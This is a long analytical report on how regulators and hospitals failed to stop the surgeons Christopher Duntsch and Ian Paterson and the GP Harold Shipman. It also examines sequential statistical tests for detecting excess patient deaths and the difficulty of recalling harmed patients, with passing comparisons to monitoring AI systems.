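Dallas Medical Center was looking for spine surgeons in July 2012. Its chief executive, Raji Kumar, testified that Duntsch said he was leaving Baylor for "political reasons" and mentioned a single complication. The hospital checked the NPDB and found nothing. Around July 20, after receiving what Kumar called a "clean slate" from Baylor, the hospital gave him temporary privileges while it finished checking his references.

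On July 24 he operated on Floella Brown and damaged an artery that supplied her brain. She had a stroke and later died. The next morning, while Brown was unresponsive upstairs, Duntsch began an elective operation on Mary Efurd. The staff said repeatedly that he was putting the hardware in the wrong place, but he left it in muscle and cut off a nerve root.

Dallas Medical Center's chief of surgery testified that the hospital revoked Duntsch's privileges on July 27. ProPublica writes that it let him resign. Either way, it did not report him to the NPDB, although hospitals must report revoking a surgeon's privileges over competence. Baylor sent Dallas Medical Center its fuller answer about Duntsch on August 31, five weeks after he had operated on Brown and Efurd. It said that he had failed to meet the standard of care with both Summers and Martin.

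A more careful hospital could have learned about Duntsch's record at Baylor in time. Methodist Hospital in McKinney refused him privileges that same summer because of "substandard or inadequate care" there. But its report to the NPDB, the first anyone made about him, is dated January 15, 2013, about six months later.

By then Duntsch had moved to an outpatient center in Frisco, where he cut a patient's vocal cords and an artery in December 2012. University General Hospital in south Dallas held a dinner in May 2013 to introduce him to local doctors, although Methodist's report had been available to the hospital for four months.

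University General had also asked Kevin Foley, who had supervised Duntsch's final year of training, to confirm that training. Foley had heard from Henderson about the injured patients in Dallas, but he vouched for the training without mentioning them. "There's no blank here for that," he told Henderson. Foley thought it improper to pass on what he hadn't seen himself. That is a defensible rule for a reference, but it meant he didn't tell the hospital the most important thing he knew.

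Randall Kirby, a vascular surgeon who had assisted at Morguloff's operation, phoned the hospital's owner to warn about Duntsch. According to the Texas Observer's *Anatomy of a Tragedy* (2013), the owner replied that Duntsch was allowed to do only minimally invasive surgery. Kirby pointed out that Kellie Martin had died during that kind of surgery. In June Duntsch operated on Jeff Glidewell, cut his esophagus and an artery, and sewed him up with a sponge inside.

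### How many patients came after each warning

Martin and colleagues count Passmore's operation as the 12th and name Morguloff and Summers as the next two patients. If the first 11 operations were on 11 different people, Summers was the 14th of 38 patients. Subtracting from 38 then gives a rough count of the people Duntsch first operated on after each warning.

| Warning | Date | Time until suspension | New patients still to come |
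|---|---|---|---|
| Summers wakes up paralyzed | February 2, 2012 | 17 months | About 24 |
| Martin bleeds to death | March 12, 2012 | 15 months | About 22 |
| Dallas Medical Center stops him | July 27, 2012 | 11 months | About 20 |

The count leaves out repeat operations, such as Efurd's, because Duntsch had first operated on her in 2011.

Duntsch operated on about 20 to 22 new patients after the medical board received its first complaint about him. The number depends on when that complaint arrived. The Texas Observer dates it to June 2012 and attributes it to a doctor who had seen Duntsch's errors at Baylor. ProPublica dates it to after the operations on Brown and Efurd.

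Injuries are harder to count. Martin and colleagues write that he injured 15 more patients after leaving Dallas Medical Center, but also that he injured 20 after the board had complaints. Adding Brown and Efurd to the 15 gives only 17. The 20 may be a count of patients rather than injuries. In 2013, before prosecutors had examined every operation, the Texas Observer reported five serious injuries and one death after the first complaint.

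### What surgeons told the board

Henderson repaired Efurd's spine on July 28, 2012. He was so shocked that he sent a photograph of Duntsch to Memphis to check that the man wasn't an impostor. He then phoned the board and said that Duntsch had killed one patient, left another quadriplegic and partly paralyzed a third. The staff told him to fill in a complaint form, which they would probably read in about 30 days.

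Kirby also called, and told the board about the injuries at both hospitals and Baylor's failure to report. Doctors made at least six more complaints over the following year. Most of the doctors had never reported a colleague before.

In January 2013 Henderson phoned the board's lead investigator, Maria Lopez, and recorded the call. "Sometimes we know that someone's bad," she told him, but proving it at a hearing took time. She said she wished the board could suspend Duntsch while it investigated, but its lawyers wouldn't agree.

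On June 23, after Glidewell's operation, Kirby sent a five-page letter calling Duntsch a sociopath who "must be stopped from practicing medicine". The board suspended him three days later, citing his "lack of competence, impaired status and failure to adequately care for his patients", as DecisionHealth reported.

### Was the law the obstacle?

Since 2003, Texas law had let the board suspend a doctor without a hearing if he was "a continuing threat to the public welfare". Board staff took this to require a pattern of harm, so one terrible operation wouldn't be enough. Irvin Zeitler, the family doctor who headed the board, gave ProPublica the same explanation. He said that complications are not unusual in neurosurgery and that the board found it hard to believe a newly trained surgeon could be so unskilled. The board took until June 2013 to establish a pattern.

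The board's spokeswoman, Megan Goode, attributed the delay to "a high bar of evidence" and said any change was up to the legislature. She denied that the board was short of money.

Zeitler's doubts would have been reasonable after one bad outcome. But even if Duntsch's first 16 operations had all been as risky as Martin's, the chance of a death among them would have been about one in 600. Martin died less than six weeks after Summers was paralyzed, and Brown and Efurd were injured on consecutive days in July. At the trial, even the defense's expert, the neurosurgeon Carlos Bagley, agreed that so many rare complications in so short a time were extremely unusual. Bagley wouldn't estimate a complication rate because he didn't know how many patients Duntsch had treated. The board may not have known either. Prosecutors sent more than 800 subpoenas for medical records and other information about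 Duntsch, and traced every patient.

The suspension is the best evidence that the board could have acted sooner. CBS DFW's *Plano Doctor Suspended After Two Patient Deaths* reported that the board had reviewed four patients. Two had died and one had a sponge left inside him, details that match Martin, Brown and Glidewell. The fourth was probably Summers, since D Magazine cites board records on his surgery. If so, three of the four cases predated August 2012.

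Between then and June 2013, Glidewell was injured, and Kirby wrote a letter that collected the whole history, including reports from other surgeons. Brett Shipp, a television reporter, had started asking the board questions, and a neurosurgeon had just joined the board. The law did not change during that time.

Allan Shulkin, a lung specialist who sat on the board in 2012, thought the existing law was strong enough. He told ProPublica that if Baylor had reported what it knew, he would have expected the board to meet within days and suspend Duntsch at once. The main obstacle, then, was how the board used the law, and Baylor made this worse by withholding the best evidence. The board's lawyers may have feared, perhaps rightly, that a court would overturn an early suspension, but they never tested this.

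Other cases in the Texas Medical Board's *Bulletin December 2013* (2013) suggest which kinds of violations the board found easy to prove. In October the board automatically suspended a doctor for defaulting on student loans. In December it placed emergency restrictions on a pain doctor after finding that the doctor had given 36 patients substandard care.

### Revocation and prison

Duntsch agreed to the revocation of his license on December 6, 2013, so the board never had to prove its case at a full hearing. The board found that he had violated the standard of care with six patients. It had only temporarily suspended his license in June, though some press accounts date the revocation to that month. Because the suspension was temporary, Henderson had feared that Duntsch would charm his way back into practice.

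Kirby, Henderson and another doctor had also gone to the district attorney, at first with little success. Prosecutors took up the case again in 2015, and police arrested Duntsch that July. At a trial that began in February 2017, a jury convicted him of intentionally or knowingly injuring Efurd and sentenced him to life in prison. According to ProPublica, he was the first American doctor to receive such a sentence for his practice of medicine.

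The appeals court upheld the conviction in December 2018. Justice Schenck (2018), dissenting in *Christopher Daniel Duntsch v. The State of Texas*, called it "a test case" for applying that criminal law to medicine. The jury applied a stricter standard of proof than any medical board must meet, but it also saw evidence on many more patients than the board had reviewed.

### What Texas changed

Texas passed its main reform, House Bill 1998, ten years after the suspension, and a different scandal prompted it. The Austin television station KXAN found 49 doctors who could practice in Texas although other states had disciplined them. The board had relied on doctors to disclose their own records, according to Attorney at Law Magazine's *Texas HB 1998*. The governor signed the bill in June 2023, and it took effect that September.

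The law requires the board to check the NPDB continuously for every doctor it licenses and to add new disciplinary actions to doctors' public profiles, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2023). A surcharge pays for the checks. The Legislative Budget Board expected the bill to cost about $1.3 million a year, matched by new revenue. D Magazine reports that the law also makes it a crime to lie on a license application and bars doctors whose licenses another state has revoked or suspended.

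These official documents predate the law, so they can't show whether it has made the board act sooner. The dates in Duntsch's case suggest that continuous checks would have done little to stop him. His file was empty until January 2013. An alert that month would have come five months before his suspension, but the board was already investigating him, and his colleagues had told it worse things than the alert would have.

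The checks should help more when a hospital does file a report, provided the board acts on it, which in the past it often didn't. Public Citizen found 793 Texas doctors who had lost hospital privileges between 1990 and 2011, and the board had taken serious action against fewer than half of them.

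## Harold Shipman: early leniency and deaths that nobody counted

The checks that Texas adopted help only when somebody has reported the doctor. Harold Shipman, a general practitioner (GP, or family doctor) in the north of England, murdered patients for 23 years. In that time the GMC, Britain's medical regulator, never received information that he was a danger to them. His victims were mostly elderly women. He typically killed them at home with an injection of diamorphine, the medical form of heroin, and then certified a natural cause of death.

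After a jury convicted Shipman of 15 murders in January 2000, the government set up a public inquiry under a judge, Dame Janet Smith. The Shipman Inquiry's *First Report* (2002) put the number of victims at 215. The *Sixth Report* explains that figure. The inquiry examined 888 cases and closed 394 in which compelling evidence cleared him. Dame Janet gave written decisions on the other 494 and found that he had killed 200 patients besides the 15 in the trial. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) adds 45 "probable" victims.

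### The warning in 1976

Shipman became a GP in 1974. While working in Todmorden, a Yorkshire town, he became addicted to pethidine, an opioid painkiller, and forged prescriptions to get it. The NZ Herald reports that a court found him guilty of eight offenses, took 74 others into account and fined him £600. He also lost his job. McKeating, a detective on the case, feared that Shipman would accidentally kill a patient and thought the General Medical Council (GMC) should erase him from the register. Shipman had already found another medical post by April 1976, when a GMC committee considered the convictions. The GMC warned him and left him on the register.

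Dame Janet declined to criticize that decision. According to the news report *Shipman Inquiry reprimands medical profession*, she found that the GMC had treated Shipman exactly as it treated other doctors in similar cases.

By the inquiry's count, Shipman killed 215 patients, all but one (Eva Lyons, in March 1975) after the GMC's warning. The later deaths are a poor measure of how bad the GMC's decision was, because as far as anyone knew at the time, Shipman was an addict who had harmed only himself, and very few addicted doctors murder their patients. Striking every addicted doctor off the register would have deprived the country of many who could recover and given others a reason to hide their addiction.

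A better criticism is that nobody monitored Shipman after he was treated leniently. He was known to have misused opioids, and he later used them to kill. In *Recommendations* (2005), the Shipman Inquiry proposed that local health bodies monitor GPs' prescribing, with particularly close scrutiny of any doctor who has misused drugs, and that pharmacists be told of any restriction on a doctor's prescribing. Neither measure would have required the GMC to guess in 1976 that Shipman was a murderer.

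### Forms that the killer filled in

Shipman later joined a group practice in Hyde, near Manchester, where he killed 71 patients, according to BBC News. In 1992 he opened a solo practice in the same town, where he killed another 143. He was extremely popular in Hyde, especially with elderly patients, according to the Gosport Independent Panel's *Unheeded warnings, the nurses' concerns and their context*, which covers deaths at a hospital during the same period.

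Shipman's popularity protected him, and so did the way deaths were certified. A GP could certify the cause of a patient's death, and the coroner, who investigates unexplained deaths, might never hear of it unless somebody referred the case. Cremation required more signatures because it destroys evidence. The certifying doctor completed Form B, a doctor from outside the practice completed Form C, and a medical referee at the crematorium also signed.

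The procedures for checking deaths depended heavily on what Shipman wrote. The inquiry thought that if the police had interviewed the referee at the local crematorium, she would have told them that he always completed his forms satisfactorily. The inquiry's *Third Report* concludes that death registration, cremation certification and coroners' investigations failed both to deter him and to detect his crimes. These procedures dealt with deaths one at a time, but only the total number was unusual. The death of an 81-year-old on her sofa in January, for example, is unremarkable.

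### The practice across the street

Doctors at the Brooke Practice, opposite Shipman's surgery, were the first to act on the number of deaths among his patients. They often signed Form C for his patients, so they knew about many of the deaths. On March 24, 1998, one of them, Linda Reynolds, took their concerns to the coroner, John Pollard.

The Shipman Inquiry's *Second Report* (2003) says she told him that Shipman had signed 16 cremation forms in three months. The Brooke Practice, which had 9,500 patients, about three times as many as Shipman, had 14 deaths of any kind in the same period. Her figure for Shipman left out burials, hospital deaths and cremations for which a doctor elsewhere had signed.

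Reynolds also said that the patients were elderly women who had died at home in their day clothes, with no sign of having been ill, and that Shipman had often found the body himself. Deborah Bambroffe, a local undertaker, had noticed the same pattern. Reynolds told Pollard that either Shipman was a devoted doctor who kept dying patients out of the hospital, or he was killing them.

### The police inquiry that cleared him

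Pollard, the coroner, passed the matter to the Greater Manchester Police, who gave it to Detective Inspector David Smith. Reynolds told Smith that if Shipman was murdering patients, he was probably doing it with a drug, and that two bodies were still at undertakers' premises. One of them, Ada Warburton's, was available for another six days. Smith never raised an autopsy with Pollard. The inquiry thought it likely that Pollard would have ordered one if he had known everything Reynolds believed, and that a drug test would have found morphine.

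Smith then asked the register office for every death that Shipman had certified in the previous six months. There were 31, but Smith most likely received only 19 or 20 certificates. He didn't notice the shortfall because he hadn't understood why the number of deaths mattered. He also hadn't asked to see the records behind Reynolds's comparison.

Alan Banks, an adviser to the local health authority who knew and respected Shipman, did the medical review. He read the records of 14 dead patients. Thirteen were women, and Shipman had been present around the time of death in ten cases. Banks didn't point this out to Smith. He said that in a few cases the notes were too sparse to support a diagnosis and that he would have referred those deaths to the coroner himself, but he suggested that the computerized records might be the reason. Nobody had told him about the comparison with the Brooke Practice.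 The inquiry found that he must have known what the police suspected and "was simply unable to open his mind" to it.

Smith did not check the national police computer, which would have shown Shipman's convictions for drug offenses. The inquiry didn't accept that Smith forgot, and thought he more likely assumed that a man like Shipman wouldn't have a record. So although Smith had just heard that Shipman might be poisoning people with drugs, he didn't know about the 1976 drug case, which the GMC had treated as an addict's lapse 22 years earlier.

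The police closed the investigation on April 17, after 24 days. Shipman killed Winifred Mellor on May 11, Joan Melia on June 12 and Kathleen Grundy on June 24. Dame Janet concluded that a competent investigation would probably have saved all three.

An undertaker's visit seems to have done more to stop Shipman than the police did. On April 2 Alan Massey, Bambroffe's father, went to see Shipman because he thought the doctor ought to know what people were saying. Massey believed Shipman was innocent, and came away reassured. Shipman, who according to Spiegelhalter and Best had murdered eight people in March alone, then stopped killing for several weeks. He seems to have stopped simply because he learned that people had noticed the deaths, which suggests that a public system for counting deaths might have deterred him even if its alarms were unreliable.

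### A forged will, then erasure

Shipman was caught because of a crude forgery. Kathleen Grundy's will left everything to him, and in July 1998 her daughter, Angela Woodruff, told the police she suspected it was forged. The police exhumed Grundy's body, found morphine, and arrested Shipman on September 7.

The GMC erased Shipman from the register only after his conviction, which came nearly 17 months after his arrest, according to the Gosport Independent Panel's chronology. By then the erasure protected nobody, since he was in prison for life and another doctor had taken over his patients.

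### What the inquiry held against the GMC

The inquiry's Fifth Report, published in December 2004, examined how the GMC had handled complaints over 23 years. The Irish Times' *Shipman report criticises UK medical watchdog* quotes Dame Janet's view that the GMC "focused too much on being fair to doctors". The Independent's *Shipman report finds doctors put own interests ahead of patients* quotes a harsher finding that the GMC had "to a very significant degree, acted in the interests of doctors". The GMC replied that it had just begun the largest reforms in its history, but Dame Janet was not convinced that these would protect patients.

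*Report on the 5th Report of the Shipman Inquiry* (2005), by the Health Professions Council, the regulator of several smaller professions, notes that the GMC's administrative staff closed 65 percent of complaints in 2003. That share would not stand out today, since California's complaint unit closes a larger one. Dame Janet also found that the GMC gave its panels no clear test for deciding whether a doctor was unfit. Out of fairness to the doctor, the GMC insisted on the criminal standard of proof, yet it let panels find facts by a bare majority, and it is hard to call a fact proved beyond reasonable doubt when two of five panelists doubt it.

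Her main structural objection was that the GMC would choose and train the panelists, audit their decisions and be able to dismiss them. She recommended that an independent body take over the hearings, and that elected doctors lose their overall majority on the council. Britain partly followed her recommendation on hearings in 2012 by setting up a separate tribunal service, which the GMC still funds.

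These criticisms matter more for other doctors than for Shipman. The report cleared the GMC of direct blame for the murders because the GMC never had enough information to uncover them. Even a strict regulator with a low standard of proof would have had no case to hear. To stop him earlier, someone would have had to look for evidence of the murders.

### A running test for excess deaths

A doctor's patient deaths are easy to count, but it is hard to tell when there are too many, because deaths cluster by chance and anyone who checks a chart every month will eventually see an alarming cluster. Factories faced the same problem during the Second World War when they tested munitions coming off the production line. Their statisticians developed sequential tests, which account for repeated looks at the data as it accumulates.

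*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applies such a test to Shipman's patients aged 65 and over and to two heart surgery datasets. The test needs only the actual and expected numbers of bad outcomes, so it would work equally well on a hospital or an AI system.

Let O be the number of deaths observed so far, and E the number expected for patients of that age and sex. The test compares two explanations of O. On the first, the patients are dying at the normal rate. On the second, they are dying at R times the normal rate, where the statistician picks R in advance. If deaths follow the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, then the data are R^O × e^(−E(R − 1)) times as likely on the second explanation as on the first. The natural logarithm of that ratio is the score:

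score = O × ln(R) − E × (R − 1)

With R set to 2, each death adds 0.69 to the score and each expected death subtracts 1. The score therefore drifts down for a doctor with a normal death rate and climbs for a doctor with twice that rate.

The alarm threshold depends on the tolerated chance of flagging a normal doctor and the tolerated chance of clearing a doctor whose patients are dying at R times the normal rate. If both are 1 percent, the threshold is ln(0.99 ÷ 0.01), or about 4.6.

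Suppose 20 deaths were expected among a doctor's patients and 40 occurred. The score is 40 × 0.693 − 20, about 7.7, well past the threshold. This means the data are more than 2,000 times as likely under a doubled death rate as under a normal one. With 26 deaths, 30 percent more than expected, the score would be −2.0, because the test is designed to detect a doubling and is weak at detecting an excess of this size.

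For permanent monitoring, statisticians usually prefer a variant called the cumulative sum chart (CUSUM), whose score can never fall below zero. Without that limit, a doctor with ten good years would build up a large negative score and could kill many people before it became positive again.

### When the alarm would have sounded

Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that the test would have flagged Shipman in 1985 or not until 1997, depending on the data they used and the doctors they compared him with. Spiegelhalter and Best describe a woman he killed in January 1986 as the 65th of his 260 confirmed or probable victims, so about three quarters of the deaths came after 1985. An alarm in 1997 would have come at most about a year before Reynolds raised hers.

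The earlier date is only theoretical. No one held death rates for individual GPs in 1985, and researchers could later reconstruct them only back to 1993. A witness statement to the Thirlwall Inquiry, which is examining the murders of babies at a hospital in Chester, uses a chart built from those later figures. The statement puts the alarm around 18 months before anyone raised concerns, which would be the autumn of 1996. At his average rate after 1992, Shipman would have killed about 40 people between then and his last murder. The true number is probably higher, because he was killing faster than that by March 1998.

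We can apply the same formula to Reynolds's figures. Her practice, the Brooke Practice, had 14 deaths in three months, so Shipman's, which was a third the size, should have had about 4.7. It had at least 16, which gives him a score of 6.4. This baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 14 deaths and his patients may have been older than hers. But even with 18 deaths at the Brooke Practice, his score would have been 5.1.

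All 31 deaths in the register over six months give a score of 12.2, but the 20 or so certificates that reached Inspector Smith give only 4.5, just short of an alarm. Smith never attempted such a comparison, but an automatic system that relied on the same register office could have failed because of the missing certificates.

### Watching thousands of doctors at once

The threshold of 4.6 suits a test on one doctor. England and Wales had about 27,000 GPs, and a 1 percent error rate would flag some 270 of them by chance. To expect only one false alarm among all 27,000, the error rate must fall to 1 in 27,000, which raises the threshold to about 10.2. The doctor in the worked example, with 40 deaths where 20 were normal, would then not be flagged.

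The higher threshold spares innocent doctors from false alarms, but more patients die before a guilty doctor is flagged. If a doctor's patients die at exactly twice the normal rate, the score rises on average by 0.39 for every excess death. It therefore takes about 12 excess deaths to reach 4.6 and about 26, or 14 more, to reach 10.2.

The inquiry commissioned a trial of the method on real data. In *Following Shipman*, Aylin, Best and colleagues (2003) built CUSUM charts for 1,009 GPs in five health authorities, using deaths from 1993 to 1999. Their thresholds accounted for the number of doctors and for differences between patients that the data didn't record. The second adjustment was important because death rates varied more than 30-fold between GPs even after adjustment for age. One setting, which they estimated would catch 97 percent of doctors with a given rise in mortality, flagged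 33 GPs, and a stricter setting flagged 12. Both groups included Shipman.

The stricter setting would have flagged nearly 300 doctors besides Shipman over seven years if scaled up to 27,000 GPs. Aylin and colleagues thought most of the extra alarms came from poor data or from doctors with many patients in nursing homes and hospices.

*An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) supports the nursing-home explanation. It followed up five of the 11 other doctors whom the stricter setting had flagged, all in West Sussex. Their patients did have high death rates, between 1.45 and 2.39 times the local rate. Doctors with more of those deaths in nursing homes had higher rates, with a correlation of 0.95. Two experienced GPs read the notes of 153 patients who had died and found no evidence of poor care.

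The table shows the simple formula's results for some of these cases, with R set to 2 and without Aylin and colleagues' adjustment for unrecorded differences.

| Case | Expected deaths | Observed deaths | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 20 | 40 | 7.7 |
| Shipman, cremation forms known to Reynolds, three months | 4.7 | 16 | 6.4 |
| Shipman, deaths in the register, six months | 9.3 | 31 | 12.2 |
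| Shipman, certificates the police probably received, six months | 9.3 | 20 | 4.5 |
| A West Sussex GP with many nursing-home patients, 1999 | 20.9 | 50 | 13.8 |

The West Sussex doctor scores higher than Shipman, partly because the count covers a whole year. A higher threshold protects doctors from bad luck, but it doesn't help a doctor whose patients are unusually frail. Protecting that doctor requires adjusting the expected number of deaths for nursing home residents, but the West Sussex patient database did not routinely record which patients lived in nursing homes.

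An alarm is therefore only a reason to investigate. Digital Health's *Data Improvements Essential to Make GP Monitoring Work* (2003) reports the researchers' warning that a chart can show which doctors stand out but not why. The investigation is also the step most likely to go wrong. In West Sussex, neither reviewer would endorse the death certificate in 39 of the 153 cases. Billett and colleagues attributed this to thin notes, and they were probably right, but Banks had given Smith much the same explanation for the gaps in Shipman's records. A reviewer who expects to find a good doctor can excuse missing notes whether the doctor kept poor records or was hiding a killing. An autopsy could have distinguished the two, but the number of unendorsed certificates alone can't.

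### Whether Britain adopted it

The inquiry's Fifth Report recommended that the Department of Health develop a national system for monitoring death rates among GPs' patients, with a consistent way of investigating the doctors it flagged. It also recommended that every practice keep a register of deaths. *Safeguarding Patients*, the UK government's 2007 response, treated mortality figures as one kind of information about a practice, alongside prescribing data and negligence claims.

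Britain does not appear to have gone on to build a national system for flagging unusual death rates among GPs' patients. Cost was one obstacle. Billett and colleagues found their investigation of five doctors slow and expensive, though it covered only one year for each.

Another was a plan to register patients with a practice instead of with an individual doctor, which Spiegelhalter and Best said would complicate any monitoring system. If a doctor whose list would normally have 20 deaths a year kills ten patients a year, deaths on that list are 50 percent above normal. In a practice of seven doctors with lists of that size, the same ten killings raise deaths by only 7 percent, which a test tuned to find a doubling would miss. Shipman killed a third of his known victims while working in a group practice.

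*Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (2011) proposes sequential tests for the continuous surveillance of healthcare organizations. Organizations have enough deaths for a moderate excess to be detectable, but one dangerous doctor is easier to miss at that level.

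## Ian Paterson: a partial restriction and the search through past patients

Unlike the GMC in Shipman's case, the hospitals where Ian Paterson worked as a breast surgeon, near Birmingham, England, had plenty of evidence against him. Colleagues first raised concerns about his operations in 2003. In December 2007 his main employer told him to stop performing one type of operation but allowed him to continue with the rest, which he did until 2011.

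That employer was the Heart of England NHS Foundation Trust, part of the publicly funded National Health Service (NHS), which had hired him at Solihull Hospital in 1998. He also treated private patients at two hospitals, Parkway and Little Aston, which the company Spire Healthcare took over in 2007. According to a ministerial statement, the House of Commons' *Paterson Inquiry* (2020), he saw 4,424 patients at the trust, of whom 1,207 had a mastectomy, and 6,617 in private hospitals, of whom 4,077 had surgery. Patient Safety Learning's *Government response to the independent inquiry report* (2021) estimates that he could have harmed more than 1,000 of these patients.

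### Incomplete operations and needless ones

A mastectomy removes a breast, usually to treat cancer. Paterson left some tissue behind to preserve the patient's cleavage, a technique called cleavage-sparing mastectomy. Cancer can return in that tissue, and most of the patients didn't know it was there. The families' lawyer, Kashmir Uppal, described it as "hidden underneath a neat reconstruction" in Shoosmiths' *Ian Paterson inquest opened into the death of Eunice Jones* (2022).

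Many of his private patients, by contrast, had no cancer and needed no operation. The Paterson Inquiry's *Report of the Independent Inquiry into the Issues raised by Paterson* (2020), which draws on evidence from 211 patients or their relatives, describes how he exaggerated scan results to justify surgery. More than 30 of the private patients who gave evidence had learned years later that their surgery was unnecessary. He had a financial incentive to treat people privately, and he often gave insurers the billing code for cancer when the patient didn't have it, though he denied miscoding.

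Needless surgery is hard to detect from patients' outcomes. A manager at Spire told the inquiry that Paterson's infection rates, repeat operations and complaints had never looked unusual. The inquiry thought this unsurprising, since many of his patients weren't ill. Healthy people usually recover well from operations, so a test that counts bad outcomes, like the one statisticians ran on Shipman's patients, could make a surgeon like Paterson look better than an honest colleague. A more promising check compares surgeons by the share of their new patients who have an operation. Mechen, Sargeant and Martin (2014), in *Independent review of the governance arrangements at Spire Parkway and Little Aston*, recommended that Spire keep exploring this check.

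### Four years of reviews before the restriction

Good Hope Hospital, where Paterson worked before Solihull, suspended him for a time in 1996 after he exposed a patient to harm during an operation. It then had his surgery supervised until it trusted him to work alone. In 1998 Solihull appointed him as a specialist breast surgeon, although he had trained as a general surgeon and first specialized in blood vessels.

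In 2003 an oncologist at the trust warned that Paterson was leaving tissue behind and putting women at risk. A senior doctor investigated and reported in 2004, but the trust did not act on everything in the report. In spring 2007 a newly arrived breast surgeon and two oncologists also raised concerns. The trust then commissioned a review of Paterson's conduct and had a surgeon from elsewhere review his operations. That December six colleagues wrote to the chief executive, Mark Goldman.

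The trust then told Paterson to stop doing cleavage-sparing mastectomies and shaves, the follow-up operations that removed tissue he had left behind. For six months, its medical director took over the meetings where specialists discussed each patient's treatment. The trust also moved one of the complainants to another part of the organisation.

One colleague told the Paterson Inquiry that he had urged Goldman to suspend Paterson. In his account, Goldman replied that the trust had no evidence of actual harm and that Paterson might sue. Goldman was particularly worried that the private hospitals would suspend him too, because Paterson could then claim for the loss of his large private earnings as well. Van Wey attributed the same fear to hospitals in Texas, though the evidence for it here is one witness's memory of a phone call.

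The trust's managers spent years looking for data on whether cancer returned more often in Paterson's patients, which takes a long time to show, but they didn't need that data to act. Sir Ian Kennedy, a lawyer who reviewed the trust's conduct in 2013, pointed out that Paterson had not obtained consent for a partial mastectomy. According to The Independent's *Hundreds of breast cancer patients kept in the dark by hospital trust*, Kennedy thought this gave managers grounds to intervene from the start.

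### Nobody checked whether he obeyed

The trust handled the matter as a confidential personnel case, so patients and most staff knew nothing of the instruction. Even new managers didn't always hear about it. Mark Newbold, who became chief executive in August 2010, had the impression that things had quietened down.

The only direct check was in 2008, when the trust invited Martin Lee, a breast surgeon from elsewhere, to watch Paterson operate on five patients. Lee saw no cleavage-sparing mastectomies, but he was uncertain whether the operations were complete. A surgeon can follow the rules while he knows he is being watched, so five observed operations are weak evidence about the rest. In about 2010, Lee asked what the trust had done about his report and found that it had done very little. The trust did not start investigating whether Paterson had broken the December 2007 instruction until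 January 2011.

On December 20, 2007, Goldman wrote to Ruth Paulin, the director of Spire's Parkway hospital, about the restriction, and she told Paterson to stop the procedure there too. Mechen and colleagues found no evidence that she arranged to monitor him or told anyone beyond the chairman of the hospital's medical committee. The trust didn't tell Little Aston until May 2008. In January 2011 the trust told Parkway that a patient there appeared to have had an incomplete mastectomy in January 2009, a year after the restriction. Mechen and colleagues found no sign that Will Knights, by then the director, investigated.

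Spire also failed to enforce a much simpler ban. Paterson performed colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera, in the private hospitals although he no longer did them for the NHS. Managers raised this with him at least nine times between 2004 and 2009. Parkway told him to stop in January 2008, but he then did eight at Little Aston that year and nine the next. A colonoscopy requires special equipment and trained staff, so he couldn't have done one without help. Mechen and colleagues thought the sure way to enforce the ban was to tell the theater staff about it, but there is no evidence that managers ever did.

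An incomplete mastectomy is harder to police because it looks like a permitted operation until somebody examines the tissue left behind. Operating room staff could not have enforced the restriction by refusing to set up the room. Someone would have had to examine Paterson's patients afterward, and neither the trust nor Spire arranged that.

The private hospitals relied mostly on reassurance from people who had a reason to give it. In September 2008, two family doctors complained that Paterson was overtreating patients and asked for an audit by an independent breast surgeon. His breast care nurse, who was his closest associate at Spire, did the audit instead. The trust wrote to Spire that his yearly appraisals were satisfactory, but none of its letters mentioned the investigation. In September 2009, the trust's medical director wrote that cancer recurrence among Paterson's patients was within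 acceptable limits, without adding that the cancer unit that supplied the figures had repeatedly warned him they were incomplete. The trust knew the most about Paterson and, like the Dallas hospitals that passed Duntsch along, withheld the most serious information.

Even with better monitoring, Paterson could have obeyed the ban and gone on operating on healthy people, because the ban covered only the fault that the trust knew about. Reports of needless surgery reached Spire's managers in October 2011, after he had stopped work. At a meeting that month, specialists who worked at both the trust and Parkway described patients with normal scans whose family doctors had received letters suggesting serious abnormalities.

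Nobody has published a count of the patients Paterson treated under the restriction. At his average rate, he would have performed mastectomies on about 300 women at the trust between December 2007 and May 2011, and operated on about 1,000 private patients. Many of those operations were presumably sound.

### From exclusion to erasure

An oncologist approached Newbold in a parking lot, and several former patients came to see him. Newbold then excluded Paterson from the trust on May 13, 2011. Spire let Paterson work as normal for another week, then told him not to operate, but he performed breast surgery there until May 31 and general surgery until June 8. Spire suspended his privileges in August.

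The GMC had received the first of four complaints by December 2010. It too began with a partial measure, restricting his breast practice in July 2011. It suspended him in October 2012. In April 2017 a jury convicted him of 17 counts of wounding with intent and three of unlawful wounding, against ten private patients he had treated between 1997 and 2011. The Court of Appeal raised his sentence from 15 years to 20. He was erased from the register after the conviction, when he had already been unable to practice for more than four years.

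The GMC later investigated four of the doctors who had complained about Paterson in 2007, because they had worked alongside him. The inquiry accepted that their complaints hadn't directly caused the investigations, but some of the four believed that speaking up had drawn attention to them.

### Finding the patients

Suspending Paterson protected future patients, but it did not help women who still had breast tissue they thought he had removed. Someone had to find these women, examine them and tell them. The trust began this work 18 months after it restricted Paterson, by inviting 12 women to an appointment.

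| Period | NHS trust | Spire |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2010 | Invites 12 high-risk patients, then extends the recall to 37 | No recall |
| July 2011 to May 2012 | Recalls all mastectomy patients, in stages | Recalls mastectomy patients, in stages |
| October 2012 to 2013 | Recall closed | Recalls patients who may have had needless surgery |
| 2014 to June 2015 | Starts an independent review of all surviving mastectomy patients | Reviews and recalls the remaining breast patients |
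| October 2017 | Finishes the independent review | |

Paterson himself helped keep the first recall small by telling colleagues that he had left tissue in only a handful of women, and that a wider recall would upset thousands of people for nothing. The risk of needless upset was real, since about a tenth of the patients who spoke to the Paterson Inquiry learned at their recall appointment that their treatment had been correct. But the trust was relying on the word of the man under investigation, and when it finally recalled everyone, the number of women affected was in the hundreds.

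The records were another obstacle because Paterson had written many of them. The notes did not show which patients had had a cleavage-sparing mastectomy, and scans could not show this after a reconstruction. Spire used treatment codes to choose which patients to recall. Mechen and colleagues found that it recalled some women several times and missed others because Paterson had miscoded operations. A temporary worker at Spire told the inquiry that a nurse had ordered her to destroy the contents of 20 to 50 patient files. Anyone re-examining an AI system's past work from logs the system wrote would face the same difficulty.

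Both organizations also struggled to find independent surgeons for the reviews, and England had no national guidance on how to run a recall. At their appointments, some women met staff who had worked with Paterson, and one saw Paterson himself in the clinic. Several left still not knowing whether they had ever had cancer.

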